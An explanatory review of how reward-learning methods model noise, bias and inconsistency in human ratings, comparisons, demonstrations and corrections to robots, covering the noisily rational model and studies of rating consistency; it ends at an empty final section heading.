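# Noise and error in human feedback to robots and agents: what studies of ratings, comparisons and corrections show

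## Human feedback to robots and the optimal teacher

A person can teach a robot or a software agent by scoring its behaviour, picking the better of two attempts, showing it how to do the job, pushing it back on course or shutting it off. An algorithm turns this feedback into a goal for the machine to pursue. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Human feedback suits tasks whose goal is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. The method depends heavily on the teacher, and teachers make mistakes, have blind spots and often answer a slightly different question from the one they were asked.

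In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had a real robot arm press a green button, partly because almost anyone can see what the robot ought to do. If the gripper hovers just to the right of the button and then moves further right, someone who wants the arm to press the button soon can express that wish in at least five ways.

| Feedback | What the person does | Options the algorithm supposes the person had |
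|---|---|---|
| Rating (evaluative feedback) | Clicks "bad", or gives the move 2 out of 10 | Approve of what the arm did, or hold out for what the person had expected |
| Comparison | Watches two recordings and picks the one where the arm goes straight to the button | The two recordings |
| Demonstration | Guides the arm by hand: left, then down | Every path the arm could take |
| Correction | Pushes the moving gripper to the left | Every push the person could give, each of which bends the rest of the planned path |
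| Emergency stop | Hits the switch as the gripper descends on bare table | Freeze the arm where it is, or let it carry on |

The right-hand column follows Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), who showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that all these kinds of feedback can be treated as a choice from a set of options, each standing for some robot behaviour. Only the comparison shows the person the options. In the other cases the designer has to guess what the person was choosing between, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. Designers guess differently. For example, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, read a correction only as a preference for the corrected path over the robot's original one, which is a much weaker claim than that the person gave the best possible push.

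### States, actions and what they are worth

A state is the situation the agent is in. For Yu and colleagues' arm, it consisted of the positions of the gripper and the button. An action is something the agent can do next. The arm could move left, right, forward, backward or down by about four or five centimetres. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, such as "go left until the button is underneath, then go down".

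The reward function defines the goal by assigning a number to each step. Yu and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. The reward was 0.4 to 0.5 for a move towards the button, −0.4 to −0.5 for a move away, 10 for pressing the button, and −1 for going down in the wrong place.

Reward covers a single step, while the action value, written Q, also includes the rewards that follow. In a slightly simplified example, each sideways step is worth plus or minus 0.5, and rewards are multiplied by 0.9 for every step of delay, a common way to favor earlier rewards. The gripper starts one step to the right of the button. Moving left gives 0.5 now, and the press that follows gives 10, discounted to 9, so the action value is 9.5. Moving right gives minus 0.5 and leaves the arm two steps from the button. If the arm acts perfectly from there, the action value of moving right is about 7.6. The difference of 1.9 is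 the regret of moving right, meaning how far that choice falls short of the best one.

The advantage of an action is its action value minus what the policy would get on average from that state. A perfect policy always goes left here, so its average is 9.5 and going left has an advantage of zero. A half-trained policy that goes left or right at random here, but acts well everywhere else, averages only about 7.9, so going left has an advantage of about 1.6. The same move is therefore worth 0.5, 9.5, 0 or 1.6 depending on the quantity used, and a person who rates it 7 out of 10 could have any of these quantities in mind.

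### The assumption of an optimal teacher

An optimal teacher always gives the best feedback available under the goal the robot is meant to learn. Jeon and colleagues express this as a constraint that whatever the person chose must have a reward at least as high as every other option in the set. Their general model allows for human error, to a degree set by a number called the rationality coefficient, and the optimal teacher is the limit as that number goes to infinity. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the behaviour, each choice becomes a linear inequality on the weights, so a comparison cuts the space of possible goals in half and rules out one half.

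Suppose the reward depends on whether the arm presses the button and how many moves it makes. Recording A presses the button in three moves, and recording B does so in seven. If a person picks A, the algorithm infers that the weight on extra moves is zero or negative. If the same person later picks the slower recording of a similar pair by accident, that answer requires the weight to be zero or positive. Only zero satisfies both constraints, so the algorithm infers that the person does not care how many moves the arm makes. No later answer can correct this error, because constraints only remove candidate weights.

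Larian and colleagues point out that one optimal demonstration implies many inequalities, because it beats every alternative the demonstrator could have shown, whereas a comparison, a correction or an emergency stop implies only one. In their analysis, demonstrations therefore narrowed down the goal fastest when only five pieces of feedback were available. For the same reason, a faulty demonstration that is treated as optimal introduces many false inequalities at once.

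Why would anyone build on such an assumption? Part of the answer lies in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as that of extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". As Jordan Alexander explained in 2018 in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, optimality is what made the problem solvable. Call the expert's action in each state action 1. Ng and Russell proved that the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

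(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ give the chances of moving from one state to another under the expert's action and an alternative, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount (the nine-tenths above). The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state if the expert carries on as before. The inequality therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Because the inequality is linear in the unknown R, linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can find R. Without the assumption that the expert acts optimally, there would be no such inequality to solve, and any behaviour would fit any goal, given suitable mistakes.

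Many reward functions fit the expert's behaviour even if the expert is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so Ng and Russell added a preference for small rewards that clearly separate the expert's action from the next best. They treated optimality as an assumption rather than a finding about people, and named suboptimal behaviour as an important open problem.

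Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed less of the expert. They wanted to learn tasks such as highway driving, for which they doubted they could write down a reward function. Their expert tries to maximise an unknown reward "without necessarily succeeding", and their algorithm finds a policy that performs about as well as the expert does. It isn't guaranteed to do better, so if the expert habitually overshoots the button, the robot may too. The algorithm also may not recover the true reward function.

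Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with the researcher Rohin Shah, said that the simplest option is to assume people pursue their goals optimally, but that this is false. Programming in exactly how people fall short would require knowing how they do. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports that reward learning still typically assumes the teacher is optimal or "noisily optimal", meaning right apart from random slips. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran their baseline experiments with an infinite rationality coefficient before adding noise. A computer generated all of their feedback, and they called for studies with people to find realistic values.

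### Slips, biases and answers to another question

Random error varies from one occasion to the next and has no fixed direction. For example, a teacher watching a clip of a robot arm moving towards a button might mean to click "good" but hit "bad", then click "good" on seeing the clip again. Averaging over enough repetitions will usually remove such errors, provided the right answer is more likely than the wrong one.

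Simulations model teacher error in at least two ways. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts a programmed teacher that errs mainly when two behaviours are nearly equal with one whose answers flip at a fixed rate, 10% or 15%, however obvious the case. The difference matters on the button task, where preferring a four-move path to a three-move path leaves the goal mostly intact, but preferring a miss to a press is much harder to reconcile with any sensible reward. Both teachers are simulated, so only measurement can show whether people resemble either.

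Systematic error recurs in the same direction. For example, a teacher who watches the arm on video from the front and cannot judge depth might approve whenever the gripper comes down a few centimetres behind the button, and would do so again on every replay. With this kind of error, repetition does harm, because a hundred identical wrong answers look like strong evidence.

Limited attention can also produce errors with a pattern. Merker and colleagues describe a person teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen who steers well clear of the hot stove but does not consistently keep the blade away from people. Each lapse might go in either direction, but the lapses repeatedly affect the same aspect of the task. In the simulations in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), errors that depended on features of the behaviour could be harder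 for noise-filtering software to detect than uniform errors, because they correlate with the features the algorithm is trying to learn about.

Another problem is model mismatch, where the teacher's feedback is sensible but the algorithm misinterprets what it measures. For example, a robot arm that flailed yesterday might get near a button today but miss it, and the teacher might give it 8 out of 10 for the improvement. An algorithm that treats the 8 as a rating of the behaviour itself will score a near miss almost as highly as pressing the button.

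Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether the rewards people give match the kind of reward that reinforcement learning is designed for. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked 34 people to watch two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and to write down how they would help. Some responses compared the robot with its earlier performance ("the robots aim has improved a lot"), and others judged it against the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). Some people said they would deliberately hold back and let the robot continue, which is a problem for any algorithm that treats silence as approval. The participants could not intervene, so the study records what people think they would do, which may differ from what they do with a robot in front of them.

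Corrections can also fail to match what an algorithm assumes about people. When a person takes control while the robot is acting (an intervention), the algorithm can also learn from the timing, but only if it correctly models when people step in. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people give a competent robot more leeway before correcting it. If so, a late push in the button task may reflect trust in the arm, and the person may not have liked its path up to that point.

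All of this also varies between people. Suppose ten people watch the arm reach the button by a slow, wide arc. Six call it good, four call it bad, and each gives the same answer a week later. Pooled together, their answers look like those of one teacher who says "good" at random 60% of the time. The four may be stricter, care more about speed, or have a worse view of the screen, but an algorithm that models everyone as one teacher has to treat their disagreement as noise. The same person can also give different feedback at different times. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) includes the person's knowledge and exhaustion in the state on which feedback depends.

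### What a study can measure error against

To count errors, a researcher needs something to count them against, and the choice largely decides which departures can show up.

The easiest standard to obtain for checking a person's answer is their own earlier answer. Yu and colleagues showed each online worker 100 three-second clips and then, without mentioning it, the same 100 again; three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repeat. A changed answer reveals an inconsistency, which could come from a slip, a drifting standard or a second thought about the task. Unchanged answers are much less informative, because a person can be consistent without being a useful teacher. A worker who clicks "good" 200 times in a row teaches the robot nothing, and the teacher who misjudges depth is consistently wrong. The interface can also make answers more consistent. In *Boosting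 Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), users scoring a simulated button press saw four earlier attempts with their scores alongside each new one, and could revise the old scores.

Comparing a person's answers with other people's can reveal individual quirks that don't show up when checking whether the person answers consistently. But it doesn't establish who is right. If everyone watches the robot through the same badly placed camera, most of them can make the same mistake, and a person who disagrees with the majority may just have different preferences.

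An experimenter can instead assign the goal, as Yu and colleagues did with written instructions and a video of a person pressing the button. Clear cases then have a right answer, because pressing the button is better than missing it. But "press the button" doesn't specify how bad a detour is, and participants may judge by a goal of their own without saying so. The method also can't show what people would have wanted if they hadn't been given a goal.

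A hand-written reward assigns a number to every move, so a researcher can check each rating separately, but the numbers are still someone's guess. In the simplified button reward, before any discount for delay, a step away subtracts 0.5 and the step back adds 0.5, so moving back and forth carries no penalty. A teacher who gives this behaviour a low rating disagrees with the formula but is arguably right. Metz, Lindner and colleagues note that a true reward function might not exist where the judgement is subjective, as with aesthetic preferences.

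A trained reference policy lets researchers compare feedback with the long-run consequences of an action. If an obstacle stands between the gripper and the button, the right move may be away from the button, which gets a low step-by-step reward but a high action value. Yu and colleagues compared people's ratings with several quantities from such a policy, including the advantage of each move and its rank among the alternatives. However, any fault in the reward used to train the policy also affects these quantities. The policy's quality matters too, because under an optimal policy no action has an advantage above zero, so a rating of "good" cannot correspond to a positive advantage.

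Using two of these standards together helps to identify random error. A teacher who gives the same answers twice but disagrees with the reference policy is probably not making random mistakes. The teacher may be unable to see how far away the button is, or may be praising the arm for getting closer than it did yesterday. Both would produce the same figures, so telling them apart requires asking the teacher, or changing the question and seeing whether the answers change.

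## The noisily rational teacher

An algorithm that treats its teacher as optimal cannot recover from one accidental answer, because every answer removes candidate goals for good. The usual repair is to let an answer make some goals more likely and others less likely without ruling any of them out. That takes a formula for how often a teacher errs, and most researchers use the same one. In the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rational, better choices are exponentially more likely but mistakes remain possible. The chance that a person picks option c is

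P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)).

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over all the options the person had, and β is the rationality coefficient. With two options, only the gap between their rewards matters. If the rewards differ by one unit, the person picks the better option 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula from a person who settles for good enough. If a designer knows only how far someone's choices fall short of the best on average, many patterns of choice are possible. The formula gives the most random of them, which adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a lower β. This makes the formula a reasonable guess for a designer who knows little about the teacher, but the derivation isn't evidence that people's mistakes follow it.

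### Ramachandran and Amir's model

Several lines of research brought the formula into robot learning at about the same time. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to infer a goal from an expert's actions. They objected to the common practice of returning a single reward function, since there is usually too little information to choose one, so their method returns a probability for every candidate.

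They make two assumptions about the expert. The expert is trying to maximise total reward, and the expert's policy stays the same throughout. Because the policy never changes, they treat each action as a separate piece of evidence. The probability of seeing action a in state s, if the reward function is R, is

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)) / Z.

Q\* is the value of an action if the expert acts perfectly afterwards. The confidence parameter α, the same quantity as β, is how much the designer trusts the expert to choose well. Multiplying the likelihoods of the observed actions adds their exponents, so the likelihood of the whole record is proportional to exp(α Σ Q\*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)).

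Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the sum of exp(αQ\*) over every action available in that state, with η in place of α. This sum changes with the reward function, so it has to stay in the calculation. A candidate reward that made every action worth 10 more would greatly increase the numerator without making the observed action any more likely. Ramachandran and Amir include Z in a single overall constant in their posterior, so anyone implementing the method from their paper needs to restore Z.

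Bayes' theorem then multiplies the likelihood by a prior, the probability of each reward function before any evidence. Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors. A uniform prior suits a designer who knows nothing about the reward. Gaussian and Laplacian priors favour rewards near zero, which suits problems where most states hardly matter. A Beta prior suits planning problems where a few goal states are worth a lot and the rest very little. If the expert is optimal and the full policy is known, Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior.

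The button task shows the method's advantage. Moving towards the button had an action value of 9.5 and moving away 7.6. Suppose the algorithm starts by assigning equal probability to two possible targets, the button on the left and a spot equally far to the right. At α = 1, one move to the left raises the probability of the button to 87%. If the person starts from the same place four times and moves left three times and right once, the probability is about 98%. Under the optimal-teacher assumption, the same four moves would eliminate both targets.

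With a reward for each of hundreds of states, nobody can compute the posterior directly, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their procedure, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a random reward function from a grid of possible ones and work out its best policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one under the proposed rewards, and if not, update it. A few steps of recalculation are usually enough, because a small change in reward rarely changes the policy much.
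4. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two reward functions. If the proposal is more probable, move to it. If it is half as probable, move with a probability of one half, and so on.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In the long run, the walk visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability, so the average of the visited points estimates the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for this average reward also has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. Choi and Kim built a five-state chain in which the data showed the optimal action in every state, but the average reward still led to a wrong action in one state because the average included many reward functions that contradicted the data. They use the single most probable reward function instead.

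Ramachandran and Amir tested their method only on simulated experts, so they did not measure human error. They generated random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two kinds of expert: one that learned by trial and error but had to stop before it reached the best policy, and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. On both kinds of data, their method recovered the reward and the policy substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. They write that the method does not need to "assume that the expert is infallible". The possibility of expert error is an assumption built into the method, so the paper is not evidence that people give faulty feedback.

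The simulated experts did not follow the formula either. A planner that looks too few steps ahead makes the same short-sighted choice each time it reaches the same place, which is a systematic error. So the experiments offer some evidence that the method can cope with errors the formula doesn't describe, at least when the expert is close to optimal.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the slow sampling and learns from raw images of Atari games, but it still uses the 2007 likelihood, the formula for how the expert chooses.

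### One rule for several kinds of feedback

In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the expert gives only demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to other kinds of feedback by treating each one as a choice from a set of options, an approach they call reward-rational choice. For an emergency stop, the robot compares the reward of following its path so far and then standing still with the reward of the path it had planned.

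Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use the same framework but define the person's options differently. They assume that the person can see the robot's whole planned path and picks the best moment to stop it, so a stop also gives information about every earlier and later moment. They also treat a demonstration as a series of separate actions, because nobody can choose the full path in advance when the robot sometimes slips.

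These decisions strongly affect what the rule predicts. The rewards below are invented, and only the set of options differs from row to row.

| Feedback | Options and their rewards | Best option chosen at β = 1 | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A direct path (3) and a slower one (2) | 73% | 99.3% |
| Demonstration of a whole path | The direct path (3) and ten slower ones (2 each) | 21% | 94% |
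| Emergency stop, after Jeon and colleagues | Freeze (0) or carry on down to bare table (−1) | 73% | 99.3% |
| Emergency stop, after Ghosal and colleagues | Six moments on a path that nears the button and then leaves it (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5) | 32% | 85% |

A person with β = 1 gives the best demonstration only about a fifth of the time, because there are so many slightly worse ones. The same person would pick the better option much more often when answering comparisons. A low success rate at demonstrating therefore doesn't show that someone has a low β, unless the researcher has also correctly identified the options the person was choosing from.

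Jeon and colleagues combine feedback by multiplying the probabilities of the separate signals. Each signal can have its own β, so the model can represent a teacher who is careful with comparisons but clumsy with a joystick.

### What the rule assumes about mistakes

β looks like a single dial for the amount of error, but the formula also fixes what the errors are like, and each of its commitments can fail for an ordinary teacher.

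**Serious mistakes are rare.** Suppose two recordings of the robot arm both show it pressing the button, and one path is worse by 0.5. At β = 1, the person chooses the worse path 38% of the time. If one recording shows a press worth 10 and the other a miss worth 0, the person chooses the miss about once in 22,000 comparisons. That rate is plausible for someone weighing up the two recordings, but much less plausible for someone who has mixed up the left and right keys, because people don't make that mistake less often when the difference in value is larger.

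*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues, allowed for such slips. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), their model has the person follow the exponential rule 90% of the time and answer at random the other 10%. That 10% is also an assumption. If somebody hits the wrong key, the plain rule at β = 1 counts that one vote for the miss as 22,000 to 1 in favour of a goal that reverses the two rewards. With the random answers added, the vote counts about 19 to 1, which a couple of correct answers can undo.

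The rule also assumes that errors depend only on reward, but a video that hides depth can make two paths with very different rewards look almost identical.

**Mistakes are independent.** The model treats each answer as new evidence, as if the person decided afresh every time. Suppose a teacher wrongly believes that the slower of two paths is faster, and gives the same wrong answer all five times the pair is shown. If the paths are one reward unit apart and β is 1, each wrong answer favours the reversed preference by 2.7 to 1, and all five together favour it by 148 to 1, even though the teacher made only one misjudgement. Tiredness causes a related problem, because a lapse late in a session makes another lapse more likely. Ramachandran and Amir assume an unchanging policy, which rules out a teacher who is getting tired or still learning the task.

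**Mistakes centre on the right answer.** At any β above zero, the best option is the most likely one. But a person who guides the arm by hand might always stop 3 cm past the button. Suppose the possible stopping points run from 3 cm short to 3 cm past in steps of 1 cm, and each centimetre of error reduces the reward by one unit. At β = 1, the rule gives this person a 2.4% chance of stopping 3 cm past on any one attempt. If the target were 3 cm beyond the button, the chance of stopping there would be 63%. Each demonstration is therefore about 27 times as likely under the wrong target as under the right one.

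Telling the algorithm where the target is and asking it to estimate β doesn't help much. The best-fitting value for this person is β = 0, so the model treats them as completely random, even though they do the same thing every time. No value of β can represent someone who is consistently 3 cm off. With the right model of the person, an algorithm could subtract the 3 cm.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated less tidy versions of this problem, in which some teachers gave too little weight to later rewards, some attended mainly to the most intense moment of an experience, and others overestimated the chance of a good outcome. Each teacher was noisily rational about its own distorted values, so its feedback clustered around the wrong answer, and no positive β describes it exactly.

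**Every option counts separately.** Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right and the two paths are equally good. The rule gives each a 50% chance. If the designer adds two more paths on the right that differ by a few millimetres, the chance of going left drops to 25%, although nothing about the person has changed. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) proposed a rule that avoids this sharp drop by accounting for how similar the options are, and tested it on people's demonstrations for a seven-joint robot arm. The problem hardly arises for comparisons, since they have only two options.

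### Why choices cannot reveal both β and the size of the rewards

In the formula, β and the reward appear only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. In the button example, action values of 9.5 and 7.6 with β = 1 give the better move an 87% chance, and so do values of 19 and 15.2 with β = 0.5. A careful teacher who cares mildly about the outcome can make the same choices as a careless teacher who cares a great deal, and collecting more choices won't tell the two apart. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) analyzes the same ambiguity for competing players and points out that a wrong assumption about rationality biases the scale of the recovered rewards.

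The zero point of the scale also cannot be inferred from choices, because adding the same amount to every option's value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the rule therefore gives the same behaviour whether it uses action values or advantages, which differ by a constant within each state.

The scale often doesn't matter for a robot with a single goal, because doubling all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. It matters more when the algorithm has to estimate its own uncertainty or decide how much weight to give one source of feedback relative to another. If the same person gives comparisons and demonstrations with the same goal in mind, both kinds of feedback depend on the same rewards. The algorithm can then in principle infer from the data that, for example, β is twice as high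 for comparisons as for demonstrations, but not whether the two values are 2 and 1 or 10 and 5.

Something from outside the choices has to fix the scale, and researchers have used different things:

- Many set β to 1 and let the rewards grow or shrink to fit. Economists and transport planners do the same with the equivalent parameter in their models of consumer choice. Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides, adds the warning that a parameter nobody can identify still exists.
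- Ghosal and colleagues fix the rewards. Their simulated world has tiles of four colours, and they require the four rewards, taken as a vector, to have a length of 1.
- A prior over rewards can do the job more loosely, since it makes very large rewards improbable.
- A researcher can give people a known reward to pursue and see how well they do, which is how Ghosal and colleagues estimate β.

A value of β therefore means little unless the rewards are also known. β = 1 describes a nearly perfect teacher if pressing the button is worth 10 and missing it is worth 0. If the rewards are scaled down so that a press is worth 0.1, the same β describes a teacher who does barely better than chance.

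This affects Ramachandran and Amir's own proof that PolicyWalk converges quickly if the largest allowed reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states. The rewards can be scaled back up afterwards without changing the best policy, so they say the condition is not really a restriction. But shrinking the rewards while α stays fixed also changes how reliable the expert is assumed to be. In a problem with 1,000 states, rewards no larger than 0.001 and a discount of 0.9, the values of two actions can differ by at most 0.02. At α = 1, the model then gives the better of two actions at most a 50.5% chance, so the guarantee of speed applies to an expert who is modelled as choosing almost at random.

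### Fixing β in advance

In most early methods, the designer chose a fixed value for β. Choi and Kim reported that accuracy was sensitive to that choice. They simulated experts on a 24-by-24 grid, with 240 demonstrations of 48 steps each. These experts picked at random among all actions whose value lay within a set distance of the best, so a larger distance meant a sloppier expert. Choi and Kim then ran Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with β fixed at 1 and measured how much reward the resulting policy lost.

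The losses formed a U-shaped curve. The method did best when the experts were about as sloppy as the value 1 implied, and worse when they were sloppier or more careful. It did worse with more careful experts because an algorithm set for a lot of noise treats some of their deliberate choices as random.

Choi and Kim's solution was to give the parameter its own prior and estimate it together with the rewards. This is possible despite the ambiguity because their prior on the rewards keeps the scale from drifting. With optimal experts, the estimate rose far above 1 and the losses fell. Estimating the parameter also worked better than fixing it for the sloppy experts, at every level of sloppiness they tried.

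It had less success with simulated experts who planned only a few steps ahead. Estimating the parameter still helped, but none of the algorithms Choi and Kim compared produced a better policy than the expert's own. They attribute this to the fact that such an expert plans perfectly up to the planning horizon and ignores everything beyond it, a pattern of error that no constant level of noise can represent.

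They also used records of 1,861 real trips by 20 San Francisco taxis, whose drivers weren't trying to teach anyone. The version that estimated the parameter predicted the drivers' turns and routes better than the version with the parameter fixed at 1. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward function, so this result can't show how many of their turns were mistakes.

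## How consistently people rate the same behaviour

Choi and Kim's algorithm fitted the noise level itself, but they had to assume what form the noise took. A more direct approach is to ask people the same question twice and count how often the answer changes. Yu and colleagues did this with 90 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Half of them rated each move of the button-pressing arm as good or bad, and the other 45 scored it from 0 to 10. A half-trained policy controlled the arm, so the arm made many mistakes. The 100 clips covered six attempts at the button, three of which failed. After rating all the clips, the workers saw the same 100 again without warning.

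The recordings were identical, so changes in the robot can't explain a changed rating. When a robot is still learning, ratings can also shift because its behaviour changes.

### How often people repeated their answer

The workers who answered good or bad repeated their answer on 76.3% of the clips, on average, while those who gave scores repeated the exact score on only 25.2%. Yu and colleagues then counted two scores as the same if they were within one point of each other, and then within two. The table also shows how often a worker would repeat an answer by picking every answer at random, with all answers equally likely.

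| What counts as the same answer | Observed | Random picking | Share of the gap between random and perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad: same button | 76.3% | 50% | 53% |
| Score: same number | 25.2% | 9% | 18% |
| Score: within one point | 58.2% | 26% | 44% |
| Score: within two points | 77.7% | 40% | 63% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are less consistent than good/bad ratings but that "the difference vanishes if small mismatches are allowed". This holds for the raw percentages when scores may differ by two points (p = 0.775 for the difference), but much of that consistency comes from the width of the tolerance, which covers up to five of the eleven possible scores. Relative to random picking, scores are less consistent than good/bad ratings at a tolerance of one point and more consistent at two, so the data don't identify a tolerance at which the two formats are equally consistent.

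Random picking over the whole scale is also too low a baseline for people who use only part of it. A worker who picked at random from 6 to 10 would match exactly on 20% of the clips, within one point on 52% and within two on 76%, which is close to the observed figures. Most workers didn't bunch their ratings at the top of the scale, so the group as a whole probably wasn't doing this. But the 77.7% figure is hard to interpret unless we know how widely each person's scores were spread. The same goes for good/bad ratings, where someone who says "good" to a random 80% of clips will agree with themselves 68% of the time.

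A two-point change can also reverse the feedback a robot receives. An algorithm that splits the scale at 5 treats a 4 as criticism and a 6 as praise, but the relaxed criterion counts them as the same answer.

### From changed answers to an error rate

The good/bad figure can be turned into a rough rate of random error. Suppose a worker has a settled opinion of every clip but clicks the wrong button with probability e. The two answers match if the worker clicks as intended both times or slips both times, so

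(1 − e)² + e² = 0.763.

This gives e ≈ 0.137, or a slip in about 14% of answers. This rate is lower than the 24% of answers that changed, because a slip on either viewing is enough to produce a mismatch.

The calculation assumes that workers' opinions don't change between the two viewings, that slips on the two viewings are independent, and that the slip rate is the same for every clip and worker. If workers remembered some of their answers, the true rate is higher than 14%. If their standards shifted, some of the differing answers weren't slips.

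Uneven difficulty also pushes the estimate up. A worker who always gives the same answer on 53% of the clips and tosses a coin on the other 47% would also reach 76.3%, and about 24% of that worker's answers would differ from any fixed opinion. The noisily rational model is closer to this case because it concentrates errors on close calls. An average over all the clips can't show whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated on the hard ones.

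The 14% figure also doesn't measure how often people were wrong about the robot. Consistency and accuracy can differ widely, as a small trial with a learning agent suggests. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), ten people gave an agent yes/no feedback that the researchers could check against a known optimal policy. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) report its accuracy as 48%, no better than chance. Delay is a likely cause, because the agent may have moved on by the time a person reacts, and the algorithm then attaches the answer to the wrong action. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each clip on the screen until the worker answered.

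### Drifting standards

The assumption that people have settled opinions fits poorly with Yu and colleagues' own data. The researchers compared each worker's average rating in the first hundred clips with the average in the second hundred. They counted a worker as biased if the average score moved by more than half a point or the share of "good" answers moved by more than five percentage points. By that standard, 74 of the 90 workers shifted, 48 of them towards higher ratings.

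Chance alone would produce some of these changes. If 24 out of 100 good/bad answers changed at random, the share of "good" would move by more than five points for roughly 12 of the 45 workers, but the actual number was 33. The limit for scores is harder to cross by chance. If the larger changes averaged around five points, chance would take two or three of the 45 scorers past the limit, but 41 crossed it.

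Yu and colleagues also ran a stricter test on each worker, correcting for the number of tests, and found a significant change in 15 of the 45 people who gave good/bad ratings and 27 of the 45 who gave scores. The test compares the overall level of a worker's ratings, regardless of which clip received which rating. For someone who says "good" about half the time, only a shift of roughly 20 percentage points or more would be significant, so at least 20 of that person's answers must have changed in the same direction. So for about a third of the good/bad group, much of the inconsistency looks like a change of standard, which the 14% estimate wrongly treats as random slips.

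More people became generous than became strict. Yu and colleagues suggest this was because the task looked simple and workers expected the robot to do well. The robot's performance doesn't explain the higher ratings, since it failed the same three attempts both times. Each clip appeared only twice, so the study can't show whether standards eventually settle or keep changing.

### Differences between people

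People differed from one another even more. Yu and colleagues compared every worker's ratings with those of the 44 others who used the same format. On average, a worker's good/bad ratings differed significantly from those of 58.1% of the others, and a worker's scores differed significantly from those of 84.4%.

The difference between the two percentages doesn't necessarily mean that people who give scores disagree more about the robot. The test again compares only overall levels, so two workers who each say "good" 60% of the time count as alike even if they say it about different clips. Two scorers who rank the clips identically count as different if one uses 3 to 7 and the other 6 to 10. Scores also carry more detail, which helps a statistical test detect small differences. Because people use the scale differently, an algorithm that treats one person's 6 as equal to another's will often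 be wrong.

Some of the spread depends on what the researcher asks for. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people to score a tea-making robot from 0 to 100 and another 18 to report, on the same scale, how much of the task was complete. In one recording, the robot dropped the cup at the start but went through the remaining motions. By the last step, its average score was 91, compared with 95 for a flawless run, while its average progress rating was 23. The scorers seem to have judged how well the robot was performing the later motions, which is reasonable. But in this clear case of model mismatch, an algorithm would learn from their scores that making tea without a cup is nearly perfect.

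The scorers also disagreed more with one another. Their ratings of that recording had an average standard deviation of 28.3 points, compared with 15.6 for progress. The difference was smaller in the three other recordings with mistakes, and in two of those it was not quite statistically significant.

### Do scores carry more of what an algorithm needs?

A noisier rating could still be useful if it tracked the robot's task more closely. Yu and colleagues compared the ratings with three quantities that learning algorithms are designed to infer from human feedback. The first was the action's value as a share of the total for all available actions. They associate this quantity with TAMER, an algorithm that learns from ratings as if they were rewards. The second was the advantage, used by an algorithm called COACH, and the third was the action's rank among the alternatives. They used a correlation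 that depends only on order, so it made no difference whether a worker's scores ran from 0 to 10 or from 6 to 8.

Good/bad ratings and scores did not differ significantly for any of the three (p = 0.97, 0.81 and 0.75). This doesn't mean that the ratings were unrelated to the targets, and with 45 people in each group it doesn't establish that the two formats are equally good. If anything, the result is a little disappointing for scores. Even a perfect rater who splits the moves evenly into good and bad can reach a correlation of only about 0.87 with a finely graded target, because so many ratings are tied, while a perfect scorer could get much closer to 1. Inconsistent scoring may have cancelled any advantage of the finer scale.

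### Rescaling the scores

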